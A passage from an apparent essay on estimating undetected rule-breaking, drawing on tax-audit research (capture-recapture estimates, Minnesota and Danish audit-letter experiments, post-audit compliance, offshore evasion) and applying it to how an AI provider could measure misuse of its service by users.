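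Suppose two reviewers independently read the same large batch. One finds 60 violations, the other finds 50, and 40 are on both lists. The second reviewer found 40 of the first reviewer's 60 cases, which suggests a detection rate of two thirds. If the 50 cases that this reviewer found are two thirds of the total, the total is 75. In general:

estimated total = (found by reviewer A × found by reviewer B) ÷ found by both

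Together the reviewers found 70 different cases, so the estimate implies that both missed another five. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate the size of an animal population from how many marked animals are caught in a second round of trapping.

The calculation assumes that the reviewers miss violations independently, but some violations are harder for everyone to spot. Suppose there are 100 violations. Fifty are blatant, and each reviewer catches 90% of them. The other fifty are well disguised, and each reviewer catches 20%. On average, each reviewer will find 55 violations, and about 42 or 43 will be on both lists. The formula then gives a total of about 71 instead of 100, and a detection rate of 77% for each reviewer instead of 55%.

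If some violations are disguised so well that no reviewer can recognise them, the estimate can be too low by any amount. The lists of 60, 50 and 40 would be the same if there were another 500 violations that neither reviewer could recognise. This is the best-examiner problem again, and adding a third reviewer with the same training won't solve it.

Two copies of the same AI model make a particularly poor pair of reviewers, because they are likely to overlook the same things. A provider would do better to pair a model with a person, or to give the two reviewers different information. One could read the conversations while the other checks payment records and linked accounts, since a fraudster who writes innocent-looking requests may still pay with a stolen card.

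False positives cause the opposite error by making the estimate too high. If the ten cases that only the second reviewer found were all mistakes, that reviewer found 40 real violations, all of them already on the first list, and the estimated total falls from 75 to 60. A more expert reviewer therefore has to settle the disagreements before anyone estimates the total.

### Planting cases with known answers

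A provider can also measure its detection rate directly. Its staff write conversations that break the policy, mix them in with real ones, and count how many the reviewers catch. If reviewers catch 170 of 200 planted cases, their detection rate is 85%, give or take about five points. If they also found 340 real violations, the provider would estimate a total of 400. The provider can test for false positives by planting innocent conversations that look suspicious, but it would still need a sample of ordinary conversations to estimate the overall false positive rate.

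Tax agencies can't easily test their examiners by filing thousands of fake returns backed by fake employers and bank accounts. The 1976 study came close to such a test, because the IRS held documents that its examiners hadn't seen and could use those documents to check their work. Feinstein also suggested having outstanding examiners work through a set of reference cases to measure how much the others miss.

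Planted cases are probably easier to catch than real ones, so they give too high a detection rate. Staff write the kinds of misuse they know about, mostly from cases that someone has already caught. Offenders who remain undetected do so partly because their conversations don't look like those. An invented fraud may also fit into one conversation, while a real one is scattered over three weeks of ordinary work. If reviewers catch 85% of planted cases but only half of real ones, the provider will estimate 400 violations from the 340 they found, when the true total is 680.

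Reviewers may also behave differently during a test. Someone who meets a planted violation every twenty conversations may stay more alert than someone who has read 2,000 innocent conversations in a row. Planting fewer cases helps, but measuring the detection rate then takes longer.

Real cases discovered by other means make better tests. A bank may trace a scam to an account with the AI provider, or the police may seize a suspect's computer. The provider could then show the account's conversations to reviewers who don't know about the tip. This is closer to the 1976 study, but like that study, it covers only cases that left evidence elsewhere. A test set that combines these cases with planted ones, including some by outside experts who try to evade the reviewers, would probably still overestimate the detection rate, but it would be much better than a guess.

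### When the conversation doesn't show intent

All of these corrections assume that each conversation either breaks the policy or doesn't, and that a careful enough expert could tell which, but that isn't true for some kinds of misuse.

An AI provider's policy might allow users to request a program that scans a company's computers for a known security flaw, but only with the company's permission. A security consultant and a criminal could make this request in the same words, and both could say that they have permission. Whether the request violates the policy depends on a contract that the provider has never seen.

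If 1,000 users make this request and 100 of them are attackers, a reviewer who has only the text must treat all the requests alike, and will count either 1,000 violations or none. None of the checks described above would help. Two reviewers who both flag every request agree perfectly, so double review would estimate that they missed nothing. The Rogan–Gladen correction fails because flagging every request makes the detection rate and the false positive rate both 100%, and the formula then divides by zero. Taking a vote among more reviewers would not help either, because none of them would know which users are attackers.

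Tax agencies have a version of this problem, but they can largely avoid it. GAO notes that the IRS doesn't have the data to separate deliberate evasion from honest mistakes. The tax gap includes both, though, since a person who forgot to report $5,000 owes the same tax as one who hid it.

An AI provider can do the same wherever its policy forbids the content itself. Sexual images of children are a violation whatever the user wants them for. But in hacking, fraud and much of biology, the user's purpose often separates misuse from ordinary work. A provider could count every request for a scanning program as a "risky request" and measure the total quite accurately, but it would mostly be counting legitimate work by the security industry.

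Letting reviewers answer "can't tell" and publishing a range is more informative. If reviewers of 10,000 randomly chosen accounts find clear violations in 20 and can't decide about another 80, prevalence in the sample is between 0.2% and 1%. The range comes from missing facts about those 80 accounts, so a larger sample won't narrow it.

To narrow the uncertainty about doubtful cases, the provider needs more information about the users. It could look at the rest of the account's activity, or check whether the customer is a security firm it has already verified. For a random subset of these cases, it could ask for evidence of permission, much as a tax examiner asks for receipts. Some attackers will forge the evidence. Some honest users will ignore the request, so the provider can't treat silence as proof of misuse. Asking also tells users that someone is reviewing their accounts, and some will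 change what they do.

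## What people do when audits are announced, and after they are audited

When an AI provider asks a user for evidence of permission, it also reveals that the user's activity is being checked. Tax agencies sometimes deliberately warn a random group of taxpayers that an audit is coming, then compare their returns with those of similar people who got no warning. The difference is called the announcement effect, and it can reveal tax that people would otherwise have hidden.

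### Evasion as a gamble

Economists usually start from a model that Michael Allingham and Agnar Sandmo published in 1972. In *An Evasive Topic*, Sandmo compares the taxpayer's decision to choosing between a safe investment and a risky one. Reported income is the safe investment, because the taxpayer knows how much tax will be due on it, and hidden income is the risky one.

Suppose a taxpayer earns W, faces a tax rate of t and hides an amount e. If the agency doesn't notice, her income after tax is:

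Y = (1 − t)W + te

If the agency catches her, she pays a higher rate θ on the hidden amount, which leaves:

Z = (1 − t)W − (θ − t)e

Let p be the chance of detection and U(·) the satisfaction she gets from a given income. She chooses e to make her expected satisfaction as large as possible:

V = (1 − p)U(Y) + pU(Z)

At the best choice, the expected gain from hiding one more dollar equals the expected loss:

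(1 − p) × U′(Y) × t = p × U′(Z) × (θ − t)

U′ is the value of an extra dollar, which falls as people get richer. Raising p shrinks the gain and increases the loss, so she hides less.

Take someone with an income of $100,000, a tax rate of 30% and a rate of 60% on anything the agency catches. If her satisfaction grows with the logarithm of her income, the model gives these results:

| Chance of detection, as she sees it | Income she hides |
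|---|---|
| 28% or less | All of it |
| 30% | $93,000 |
| 40% | $47,000 |
| 45% | $23,000 |
| 50% or more | None |

The last row follows from the general rule that hiding the first dollar pays whenever t > pθ, which here means p is below one half.

Tax agencies audit far fewer than 28% of returns, so the model seems to predict that nearly everyone cheats as much as possible. Sandmo gives several reasons why they don't. People act on the risk they perceive, which may be much higher than the true one. Employers report wages to the agency, so p is close to 1 for most people's main income. Some people would also feel guilty about evading, so they evade only if the gain outweighs the guilt.

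Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2010), in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, add that hiding more income also makes detection more likely. In their version, taxpayers care only about the average outcome and stop hiding income when:

p × (1 + f) × (1 + ε) = 1

Here f is the fine as a share of the evaded tax, and ε is the percentage by which the chance of detection rises when the hidden amount rises by 1%. With a 10% chance of detection and a fine equal to the evaded tax, a taxpayer would stop hiding more income when ε reaches 4. Someone who has hidden all her cash income and is considering hiding her wages too faces a very large ε, because her employer's report would reveal the evasion.

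A warning letter can change only the chance of an audit, whereas p is the chance of detection. If examiners would find a hairdresser's hidden cash in only 20% of audits, telling her that she will definitely be audited raises p to just 20%. In the example above, she would still hide everything.

### The Minnesota letters

In January 1995, the Minnesota Department of Revenue wrote to 1,724 randomly chosen taxpayers to tell them that it would closely examine the returns they were about to file, and might examine earlier years if it found irregularities. A control group of 3,449 people received no letter. *The Minnesota Income Tax Compliance Experiment* (Coleman, 1996) compared how much each group's state tax changed from the year before.

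| Group | Extra tax per person compared with the control group |
|---|---|
| Incomes up to $100,000 | $87 |
| High-risk taxpayers in that income range | $186 |
| Low-risk taxpayers in that income range | $36 |
| Incomes up to $100,000, weighted to match the population | $41 |
| Incomes over $100,000 | −$288 |

High-risk taxpayers had business or farm income and paid estimated tax during the year, usually because nobody withheld tax from that income. They had more opportunity to cheat than wage earners, and the letter raised their tax by almost 10%. The department deliberately oversampled them, so the weighted effect is less than half the unweighted one.

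The weighted figure has a margin of error of about $47, so the true effect could be zero. Coleman got a more precise result from the balance people still owed, or the refund they claimed, when they filed. This measure already accounts for most changes in income during the year. The weighted effect was $51, with a margin of error of about $35.

Some people in the groups that reacted most strongly paid extra tax before filing, presumably to avoid a penalty. Middle-income, high-risk taxpayers who got the letter were also more likely to file late (8.2% versus 4.9%). But the letter had no detectable effect on people with income from farms, rental property, partnerships or small corporations.

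Blumenthal, Christian and Slemrod (1998), in *The Determinants of Income Tax Compliance*, found that high earners reacted differently, with their reported income falling sharply relative to the control group. They suggest that wealthy taxpayers treat an audit as a negotiation. Someone who expects to haggle with an examiner over doubtful deductions has a reason to start by reporting a low income.

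This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for the fall is weak. Only about 200 high earners got the letter, and their incomes vary widely from year to year. The $288 drop in tax has a margin of error of almost $5,000. A modest fall did show up in a statistical test that gives less weight to extreme cases, although some high earners seem to have responded by declaring more. The safest conclusion is that the letter didn't have the reliable effect on high earners that it had on small businesses.

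The department also tried appealing to people's consciences. It sent about 20,000 taxpayers a letter about what their taxes pay for, and another 20,000 a letter saying that most people pay honestly. The first letter had no effect. Coleman credits the second with a modest positive effect, but average tax in that group didn't measurably change.

### The Danish experiment

Kleven and colleagues worked with the Danish tax agency, SKAT, on a much larger experiment. SKAT drew a random sample of 42,784 people, of whom 17,764 were self-employed. In 2007, it thoroughly audited half of them and did not audit the others, even when their returns looked suspicious.

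The next spring, SKAT randomly divided the employees in both halves into three groups. One group received a letter saying that SKAT would audit them. Another received a letter saying it would audit half of the people in their group. The third received no letter. SKAT couldn't practically include the self-employed, so the people with the most opportunity to evade received no letters.

SKAT sends Danes a tax return already filled in with figures from employers and banks, and they can correct it until 1 May. The letters arrived about a month before that deadline, so the researchers could see which taxpayers changed their returns and in which direction.

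Without a letter, 13.37% of people changed their reported net income. The letters raised this share by 1.65 percentage points, and almost all of the extra changes increased the tax due. Letters that said an audit was certain had about twice the effect of letters that gave a 50% chance, as one would expect if people were responding to the risk.

The letters mainly affected people SKAT had not audited the year before. In that group, the share who changed their returns rose by about 2.4 percentage points. Among people SKAT had audited, most effects were too small to distinguish from zero. Kleven and colleagues think the audit had already convinced these people that the risk was high.

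The effect may look small because most Danes had little income they could hide. The 2007 audits found evasion of about 37% of self-reported income, which only the taxpayer reports, but 0.3% of income that someone else also reported. According to NBER's *Evidence from a Tax Audit Experiment in Denmark* (2010), self-reported income was about 5% of total income but accounted for 87% of the evasion that auditors detected.

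The amounts varied too much to give a clear answer, so the researchers counted how many people changed their returns. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the threat of an audit changes behaviour, but it doesn't show how much hidden income the letters led people to report.

### Reminders and threats

A letter about an audit also reminds people to do their taxes. In Minnesota and Denmark, the comparison groups received no letter, so part of the response may have come from people who had forgotten something. To check for this, Minnesota did send 600 people an ordinary letter listing its phone numbers, but Coleman admits the group was too small to detect an effect.

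Antinyan and Asatryan (2024), in *Nudging for Tax Compliance*, tried to separate the two effects by combining 270 estimates from 53 papers. They measured whether people complied at all, for example by paying or filing. About a quarter of taxpayers did so without any message.

| Message | Increase in the share who comply |
|---|---|
| Reminder | 2.7 points |
| Reminder with a moral appeal | 4.1 points |
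| Reminder with a threat of audits or penalties | 5.9 points |

Nearly half of the effect of a threatening letter comes from the reminder. An experiment that compares a threatening letter with no letter will overstate the effect of fear, because an ordinary letter could have produced part of the same result.

These averages are fairly weak evidence about hidden income. More than half of the estimates come from people who were already late with their taxes. An agency often knows exactly what such people owe, so getting them to pay is a different task from getting a plumber to declare cash.

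The averages may also be too high. Antinyan and Asatryan found signs that researchers were more likely to report results that were statistically significant or went in the expected direction. They also cite a comparison across many fields, in which nudges tested by government nudge units had about a sixth of the effect of nudges in trials published by academics. The ranking of the messages is probably more reliable than the exact sizes of their effects.

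### Estimating hidden tax from the response

Blumenthal, Christian and Slemrod, in *Taxpayer response to an increased probability of audit*, interpret the extra tax that Minnesotans reported as evidence of earlier noncompliance. If random selection has made the groups alike, the extra tax equals the difference between what they hid:

rise in reported tax = tax hidden without a letter − tax hidden with a letter

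The amount of tax people hide can't fall below zero, so the amount they hide without a letter announcing an audit must be at least as large as the rise in reported tax that the letter causes. The agency can therefore set a lower limit on evasion without auditing anyone.

Suppose 300 of 1,000 taxpayers each hide $1,000 of tax. A letter persuades 60 of the 300 to report everything, and the other 240 ignore it. Reported tax rises by $60,000, so the agency knows that at least $60,000 was hidden, but the true amount was $300,000.

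To estimate the total from the lower limit, the agency would have to know what share of hidden tax the letter revealed. This is the same problem as not knowing what share examiners detect. People may ignore a letter because they think the agency won't find what they hid, because they expect to bargain, or because they never opened it. Anyone who doesn't file returns probably won't get a letter.

Coleman applied this reasoning to the state's roughly 1,792,000 taxpayers with low or middle incomes. An average rise of $41 implies $73 million in hidden tax, and the more precise measure, based on tax balances, gives $91 million. Coleman also added up the estimates for the groups that responded most strongly to different letters and reached about $100 million. That figure is probably too high, because a computer had picked those groups for their strong responses, which were partly due to chance.

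The department's older estimate, based on the IRS's random audits, was $300 million. Coleman suggests that $100 million may be the part the state could realistically collect, since taxpayers often win appeals and some debts are uncollectible. Another explanation is that many evaders didn't respond to the letters. Both explanations could be true, and the experiment can't show how much each contributes.

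Even the lower limit has sampling error. The $91 million estimate has a 95% range of roughly $28 million to $154 million, so a cautious analyst would say only that taxpayers had hidden at least $28 million. The range for the $73 million estimate includes zero.

The inference also depends on some assumptions:

- The extra tax must be tax that people really owed. If a frightened but honest taxpayer gives up a legitimate deduction, the agency will count the overpayment as exposed evasion.
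- The letter must not change how much people earn, or they may report a different income without having hidden any.
- The control group must not hear about the letters. The *St. Paul Pioneer Press* reported on the experiment two weeks after the department mailed them, and other newspapers picked up the story. If this frightened people in the control group into reporting more, the experiment understated the effect.
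- The letter must reach a representative group. Danish employees, for example, can't reveal what Danish builders hide.

Some people may respond by hiding more, as the high earners in Minnesota perhaps did. Their extra evasion partly cancels the tax that others disclosed, so the lower limit is still correct but less informative.

Some of the extra tax will come from people who had forgotten to report something. That tax belongs in the tax gap but not in an estimate of fraud.

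An agency can learn more from audits if it warns people first. In the example, suppose examiners would find half of any tax still hidden. Audits of 1,000 unwarned taxpayers would find $150,000 of the $300,000 hidden. In a warned group of the same size, taxpayers would disclose $60,000 and examiners would find half of the remaining $240,000, for a total of $180,000. Examiners would have missed the extra $30,000 without the warning, so warning people provides a useful check on the corrections in the previous section.

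### After an audit

People who have been audited tend to report more income afterwards, at least if the auditor found something to correct. In the Danish experiment, audits raised the net income people reported the following year by an average of 2,554 kroner, or about $490. That was 45% of the amount by which auditors had corrected the original returns. Nearly all of the increase was in self-reported income.

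*The Dynamic Effects of Tax Audits* (Advani, Elming and Shaw, 2019) followed people in the UK for much longer. It used more than 53,000 random audits of returns for 1998–99 to 2008–09 and compared the audited taxpayers with others whom HMRC could have selected. HMRC didn't tell people that it had chosen them at random. More than a third of those audited had understated their tax.

Taxpayers reported more tax for at least five years after an audit, and the increase over that time came to 1.5 times what the audits themselves had brought in. Advani, Elming and Shaw (2023) attribute 60% to 65% of all the revenue from an audit to this later increase. An agency that counts only the money its examiners assess will therefore badly undervalue audits.

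People changed their reporting only if HMRC had found errors in their returns. The change also faded faster for income that varies a lot from year to year. Advani and colleagues think this is because HMRC learns from an audit what someone really earns. If a landlord really earned £20,000 in rent last year, reporting £12,000 this year will look odd, whereas a freelance musician's income could easily fall that much. If people had just become more afraid of audits in general, the change should have faded at a similar rate for every kind of income.

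Random audits in the United States had similar effects, even though the IRS told people it had chosen them at random. Advani and colleagues cite DeBacker and co-authors, who also found later revenue of about 1.5 times the amount from the audits. The increase was mostly in income that taxpayers report themselves. *The deterrence effect of real-world operational tax audits on self-employed taxpayers* reports that, in the American study, self-employment income rose 7.5% and wages rose 0.4% over three years.

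Audits apparently don't need fines to improve later compliance. Hebous, Jia and colleagues studied random audits in Norway that carried no penalty (*Do Audits Improve Future Tax Compliance in the Absence of Penalties?*). People the auditors found noncompliant reported more accurately for the next six years.

The most important result for AI misuse is that audits improved compliance among self-employed taxpayers who had made honest mistakes, but had no effect on those who had cheated deliberately. Christiansen (2024), in *Dynamic effects of tax audits and the role of intentions*, used random audits of more than 17,000 tax returns, in which the auditors had recorded how willing to comply each self-employed taxpayer seemed. Among those who had made honest mistakes, the extra revenue after five years was 340% of what the audits had uncovered.

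Auditors can misjudge people's honesty, and some skilful cheats may have seemed merely confused. But the difference is very large, which suggests that much of the average improvement after audits comes from people who had never meant to break the rules.

### Mail audits and the bomb-crater effect

The IRS now does most of its audits of individuals by mail, about 85% in 2023, according to *Tax Audits and Their Effects on Tax Compliance* (Beer, Erard and colleagues, 2025). Mail audits usually question one or two items. They cost an average of $564, compared with $6,418 for a face-to-face audit, according to work by Boning and co-authors that Beer and colleagues cite.

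Beer and colleagues studied about 380,000 self-employed Americans who filed returns for 2014. The IRS had audited more than 3,000 of them in person and almost 14,000 by mail. These were operational audits, so the audited taxpayers were not typical. The researchers therefore weighted the unaudited taxpayers to match the audited ones on more than 200 variables, including the IRS's risk scores, and compared how each group's reported tax changed.

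They separated early audits, which began before the taxpayer filed the next year's return, from late ones, which began after it.

| Type of audit | Change in reported tax afterwards |
|---|---|
| Face-to-face, early | Up 42%, averaged over two years |
| Face-to-face, late | Up 21% |
| Mail, early | Down 3% in the first year and 6% in the second |
| Mail, late | Up 26% |

Audits of returns for 2010 to 2013 gave similar results. The matching can't rule out differences that the data don't record, so this evidence is a little weaker than evidence from random audits. But the study covers the kind of audit that most people get.

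The fall after early mail audits is small, but it is the opposite of what an audit is meant to achieve. One possible cause is the bomb-crater effect. Soldiers in the First World War supposedly sheltered in fresh craters because they believed a second shell would not land in the same place. A taxpayer who has just been audited may likewise think another audit is unlikely and cheat more. That belief is correct if the agency tends to leave people alone after an audit, but not if it picks 1% of taxpayers at random each year, because the chance of another audit is then still 1%.

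Laboratory experiments, mostly with students, have found falls in compliance after an audit. But participants may also be trying to win back the money they lost in the audit, which would produce the same fall. Advani and colleagues found no bomb-crater effect among real British taxpayers, whatever the outcome of the audit.

An audit can also reassure a cheat. If an examiner checks a builder's van expenses and ignores the cash jobs, the builder learns that the cash jobs are safe. Hebous and colleagues call this the "approval effect". It may explain some of the fall in reported tax after early mail audits, which are narrow. But late mail audits are also narrow, and they raised reported tax by 26%. Beer and colleagues tested whether the early audits dealt with different issues from the late ones, and found that this didn't explain the difference in results either. They suspect a psychological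 cause but don't know what it is.

Many people don't realise that a mail audit is an audit. Beer and colleagues cite a survey in which most people the IRS had audited by mail said they had never been audited. About 40% of recipients don't reply to the IRS's letters. Anyone who plans to influence behaviour with a written notice should first check that people read it.

### Warning the users of an AI service

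Suppose an AI provider announces that it will review accounts at random. Its classifier flags misuse in 12 of every 10,000 accounts in the month before the announcement and 8 in the month after. The provider would like to conclude that the warning prevented a third of misuse.

In a tax experiment, income that people had hidden appears on their returns. Users of an AI service file no return, so the provider sees only that its classifier found less misuse. Some users may have stopped breaking the rules. Others may be doing the same things in less obvious language, or may have left for a competitor. The provider may also have retuned its classifier that month, which could change how much misuse it finds.

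A randomised experiment deals with the last problem, because a change in the classifier affects every group. The provider could divide accounts at random into three groups. The first gets no message, the second gets a neutral reminder of the usage policy, and the third gets a warning that reviewers will examine a stated share of accounts. The reminder group lets the provider separate the effect of a threat from that of a reminder. After sending the warnings, the provider must do the reviews, as SKAT did after its letters, or users will learn to ignore the next warning.

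The classifier's flags still wouldn't show what the users had done. Suppose 24 of every 10,000 accounts were misusing the service and the classifier caught half of them. All three explanations below would reduce the number of flags to 8:

| Per 10,000 accounts | No message | Users stop | Users disguise misuse | Users leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts misusing the service | 24 | 16 | 24 | 16 |
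| Share the classifier catches | 50% | 50% | 33% | 50% |
| Accounts flagged | 12 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Extra accounts that go silent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 |

The provider needs two more measurements to tell the explanations apart. It should have expert reviewers examine a random sample of accounts in every group, without telling them which group each account belongs to. If they find as much misuse among warned users as among the others, the warned users only learned to evade the classifier. The provider should also count how many accounts in each group become inactive.

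Each group's misuse rate should include every account the provider originally assigned to that group, even those that later closed. Otherwise, a warning that scares away honest customers will raise the misuse rate among those who remain, even if misuse does not increase.

Measuring the drop in flags with the classifier takes little work, but the provider needs about 98,000 accounts in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 12 to 8. Expert review requires fewer accounts but far more work. Detecting a fall from 24 to 16 would take about 49,000 accounts per group, even if reviewers made no mistakes. At 100 conversations per account, reviewers would have to read almost five million conversations per group. Sampling by risk would reduce the work, as long as the sample still included many low-scoring accounts.

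Reviewers can learn more with less effort by studying the users who leave. Suppose 100 of every 10,000 accounts go silent without a warning, and 130 do so with one. Reviewers read the earlier conversations of all these accounts and find misuse in 3 of the 100 and 18 of the 130. The warning has probably driven away about 15 misusers, and the provider has found 18 misusers by reading 130 accounts instead of 10,000. If the classifier had flagged only 6 of those 18, it missed the other 12.

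This is the closest a provider can come to the tax agency's lower limit. It counts only misusers who respond to the warning and whom reviewers can recognise afterwards. The provider can't count all 30 extra people who leave as misusers without reading their conversations, because a warning also frightens people with nothing to hide. Taxpayers who resented being chosen complained about SKAT's letters, and Kleven and colleagues presume that these taxpayers were honest. A therapist who asks an AI model about a patient's symptoms may well leave when she learns that strangers might read the conversation. Reviewers would then do what she feared by reading her conversations to check for misuse.

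If users in this experiment disguise their requests well enough to fool the expert reviewers too, concealment will look like deterrence. Evidence from outside the conversations would help. For example, the provider could compare how many complaints from banks and scam victims lead back to accounts in each group.

A provider also cannot easily tell someone who has given up fraud from someone who now commits it with another company's model, because both accounts go silent. Two providers could run the experiment together and check whether payment cards from the silent accounts turn up at the other company, but they would miss users who change cards.

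News of the warning would spread much faster than it did in Minnesota. Someone will post a screenshot within hours, and people with several accounts may have them in different groups. The provider should put accounts that seem to belong to the same person in the same group. It could also assign whole countries or languages to a group, so that rumours mostly stay inside it, but it would need many countries or languages to get a precise answer.

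Christiansen's results suggest that warnings will work best on people who break the policy through carelessness or ignorance. These people probably far outnumber organised criminals, so they will dominate the average effect. A provider that saw flags fall by a third might have persuaded many people to stop writing fake product reviews without affecting any ransomware gangs. It should measure the effect separately for each policy category, even though the rarest ones will have far too few cases for a clear result.

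### After a ban

The studies of tax audits rely on audited taxpayers filing again the next year, as they usually do. But a banned user's record ends with the ban, so the provider can't tell from the old account whether he reformed, moved to another provider or opened a new account.

The Allingham–Sandmo model suggests that many determined misusers will come back after a ban. Losing access could ruin a software company that has built its product on an AI model, but a fraudster may lose little. Suppose he makes $500 from each account before the provider closes it, and a replacement costs $20. He earns $480 per account even if the provider catches him every time, so raising the chance of detection from 50% to 100% would hardly change his plans. They would change if the provider caught him sooner, so that he made less from each account, or if it made new accounts harder to get.

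Returning users also make the number of bans larger than the number of people banned. If a share r of all bans leads to a new account that the provider later bans, each banned person accounts for an average of 1 ÷ (1 − r) bans. The 11.4 million accounts that Anthropic banned in the first half of 2026 would then represent 5.7 million people if r is 50%, and 1.1 million if r is 90%.

Linking accounts would give a lower limit on the number of returning users, because the most careful ones, whom the provider most needs to count, change their payment cards, phone numbers and devices.

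For minor violations such as spam, a provider could randomize when it bans accounts to estimate how many banned users return, without matching new accounts to old ones. Suppose the provider has identified 20,000 spam accounts spread evenly over 200 cities. It bans the 10,000 accounts in a randomly chosen half of the cities now and the rest a week later. If the first group of cities has 3,000 more new accounts that week than the second, roughly 30% of the banned users have probably returned. The estimate will be too low if many returning users disguise their location, and too high if they each open several accounts. The method works only if a difference of 3,000 new accounts would stand out from the normal variation in sign-ups.

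For minor violations, a provider could also warn a random half of the offenders and ban the others. A warned user has less reason to open a new account, so the provider can watch what happens next, as a tax agency does after an audit. Suppose 60% of warned users stop, 25% repeat the violation and 15% leave. The provider then knows how warned users respond to being caught. It can also compare how many new accounts it matches to users in each group, to see how many people a ban only moves to another account. It should not try this with someone planning an attack, so it would learn least about the most dangerous users.

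## Violators who adapt to the way they are checked

Some violators follow the rules only while someone is checking, and others break them all the time using methods that examiners can't see. Secret random selection thwarts the first group, because they can't time their good behaviour to match a check they can't foresee. It doesn't reveal hidden methods. If a random audit picks a man whose money is in a foreign account that his bank won't disclose, the examiner will probably record him as an honest taxpayer.

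### Behaving well on inspection days

Many American air-quality monitors take a reading only once every six days, on a schedule the Environmental Protection Agency publishes in advance. In *Unwatched Pollution* (2021), the economist Eric Zou used satellite data to compare the air around these monitors on the days they were on and the days they were off. Particle pollution was about 1.6% lower on monitored days. A six-day cycle moves through the days of the week, so weekday traffic can't explain the gap. The gap was widest when a city was at risk of breaking federal limits. Cities also issued more air-quality warnings on monitored days, which suggests that local governments helped cause the cleaner air.

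Choosing the days secretly and at random would solve this problem. An AI provider can go further and draw its sample from stored conversations. Users can't behave well only in the sampled conversations if the provider chooses them afterward. The provider would lose this advantage if it followed the same accounts for months and their owners found out.

### Moving the violation to an unchecked line

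Ecuador's tax authority compared the revenue on companies' past tax returns with information from third parties, and wrote to companies where the two differed. *Dodging the Taxman* (Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal, 2017) found that companies responded by reporting more revenue, and tended to report the amount the authority knew about if the letter stated it. But they also raised their reported costs by 96 cents for every extra dollar of revenue. At a tax rate of 25%, a company that reported another $100,000 of revenue would therefore pay about $1,000 more in tax, instead of $25,000.

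The years were already over, so the companies couldn't have increased their spending in them. Some of the newly reported costs may have been real, since a shop that hides its sales may also hide the related purchases. But honest corrections are unlikely to have cancelled almost all of the extra revenue.

Something similar happened in the United States after 2011, when payment companies began telling the IRS how much each business received in card payments. Slemrod, Collins and colleagues (2017), in *Does credit-card information reporting improve small-business tax compliance?*, found only a small effect on sole proprietors overall. They then looked at businesses whose reported receipts equalled or slightly exceeded their card payments, since these were the most likely to be declaring only what the IRS could see. The new reports led these businesses to declare up to 24% more in receipts, but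 they largely offset the increase by claiming more expenses, which no third party reports.

Anyone who looked only at revenue would have judged both programmes a success. An AI provider could make the same mistake if it added checks to its chat website, saw misuse there fall, and didn't look at what the same customers were doing through its API.

### What random audits missed among the rich

The most detailed evidence on hidden methods is in *Tax Evasion at the Top of the Income Distribution* (Guyton, Langetieg and colleagues, 2025). It uses IRS random audits of 105,167 taxpayers for 2006 to 2013, including 12,003 people in the top 1% by reported income. Its evasion figures include honest mistakes, as the tax gap does.

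Before correction for missed violations, the examiners found that people had failed to report 4% of their true income. The rate was about 4% to 5% for most income groups but only 0.6% for the top 0.01%. Taken at face value, these rates suggest that the richest Americans are by far the most honest about their income.

Operational audits suggest otherwise. From 2007 to 2013, the IRS conducted operational audits of an average of 17% of taxpayers in the top 0.01% each year, and its examiners recommended $967 million a year in extra tax. Even if everyone else in the group had paid in full, the group would have evaded at least 1.2% of the tax it owed. The random audits gave an estimate below 0.05%. Chance might explain that difference. But if the operational audits found only half of the group's evasion, the true rate would be 2.4%, and the gap would be too large to explain by chance unless the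 random audits missed some of the evasion they were meant to detect.

To find out what they were missing, Guyton and colleagues used a later crackdown on offshore accounts. From 2008, the US government took legal action against foreign banks, which handed over records of their American clients. The government also let people avoid criminal prosecution if they confessed. The researchers matched tax returns to 50,020 people who took this offer and to 31,752 people who reported an account in a tax haven for the first time between 2009 and 2011. Most people in the second group had probably been evading tax too.

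By chance, the IRS had audited some of these people at random before they came forward:

- Of 187 first-time reporters, examiners had flagged fewer than five for failing to report a foreign account. Many of these audits took place before examiners routinely checked for such accounts, but even among the 41 who faced an audit after the checks began, examiners flagged fewer than five.
- Of 98 people who later confessed and whose foreign-account reporting an examiner had checked, examiners had flagged fewer than five.

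The examiners therefore caught at most 4% of the 98. These samples are small. They also leave out people who started to comply after an audit caught them, so the true detection rate was somewhat higher. But nearly 7% of everyone in the top 0.01% appears on one of the two lists, which cover only some of the evaders. That is far more than the share of rich taxpayers whom examiners found to have an unreported account.

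People on the lists had mostly chosen to come forward, so they may differ from those who stayed hidden. Leaked bank records avoid that problem, but they cover only the clients of particular firms. In *Tax Evasion and Inequality*, Alstadsæter, Johannesen and Zucman (2017) matched leaks from HSBC's Swiss bank and the law firm Mossack Fonseca to wealth records in Norway, Sweden and Denmark, and found that evasion rises sharply with wealth. The wealthiest 0.01% of Scandinavians owned 52% of the offshore wealth in the HSBC data.

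### Businesses that examiners rarely opened

Rich Americans also hide income in partnerships and S corporations. The owners report their shares of the income on their own returns, and the businesses don't pay the ordinary corporate income tax. These businesses provide less than 5% of reported income for the bottom 90% of taxpayers but about 45% for the very richest.

An examiner who audits a business owner can easily check whether she reported the share of profit that her business reported to the IRS for her. Checking whether the business reported its profit correctly requires auditing the business, which examiners seldom did during random audits of individuals. They found that owners had failed to report 4.6% of income from these businesses, compared with 37% for sole proprietors, whose books they did examine.

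The IRS had also audited a random sample of 4,515 S corporation returns for 2003 and 2004. Guyton and colleagues estimate from these audits that S corporations failed to report 19.5% of their true profit. No comparable recent study covers partnerships, because the IRS last audited them at random in 1982.

Even the S corporation audits seem to have missed some unreported profit. In large S corporations whose owners were in the top 0.1%, examiners found only about 5% of profit unreported. Yet these owners were especially likely to have joined what the IRS regards as an abusive insurance scheme, in which a business pays deductible premiums to an offshore insurer that its owner also controls. The money leaves the business untaxed but stays under the owner's control. An internal IRS review found that most of the arrangements owners had disclosed were abusive. The 5% figure may therefore be low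 mainly because examiners failed to detect abuse.

The two failures have different causes. Examiners lacked the information to find most offshore accounts, but they could have audited more of the businesses given the time, expertise and instructions. An AI provider would likewise miss some misuse because its reviewers can't recognise it and some because they never open the records that contain it.

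### Why frequent audits can encourage concealment

Guyton and colleagues extend the Allingham–Sandmo model by letting the taxpayer buy concealment. She still chooses how much income to hide, but she can also pay a fixed cost κ, for example for a shell company, to reduce her chance of detection from p₀ to p₁. Her expected satisfaction becomes:

V = (1 − pₐ)U(Y − κa) + pₐU(Z − κa)

Here a is 1 if she buys concealment and 0 if she doesn't. As before, Y is her income after tax if the agency doesn't catch her, and Z is her income if it does.

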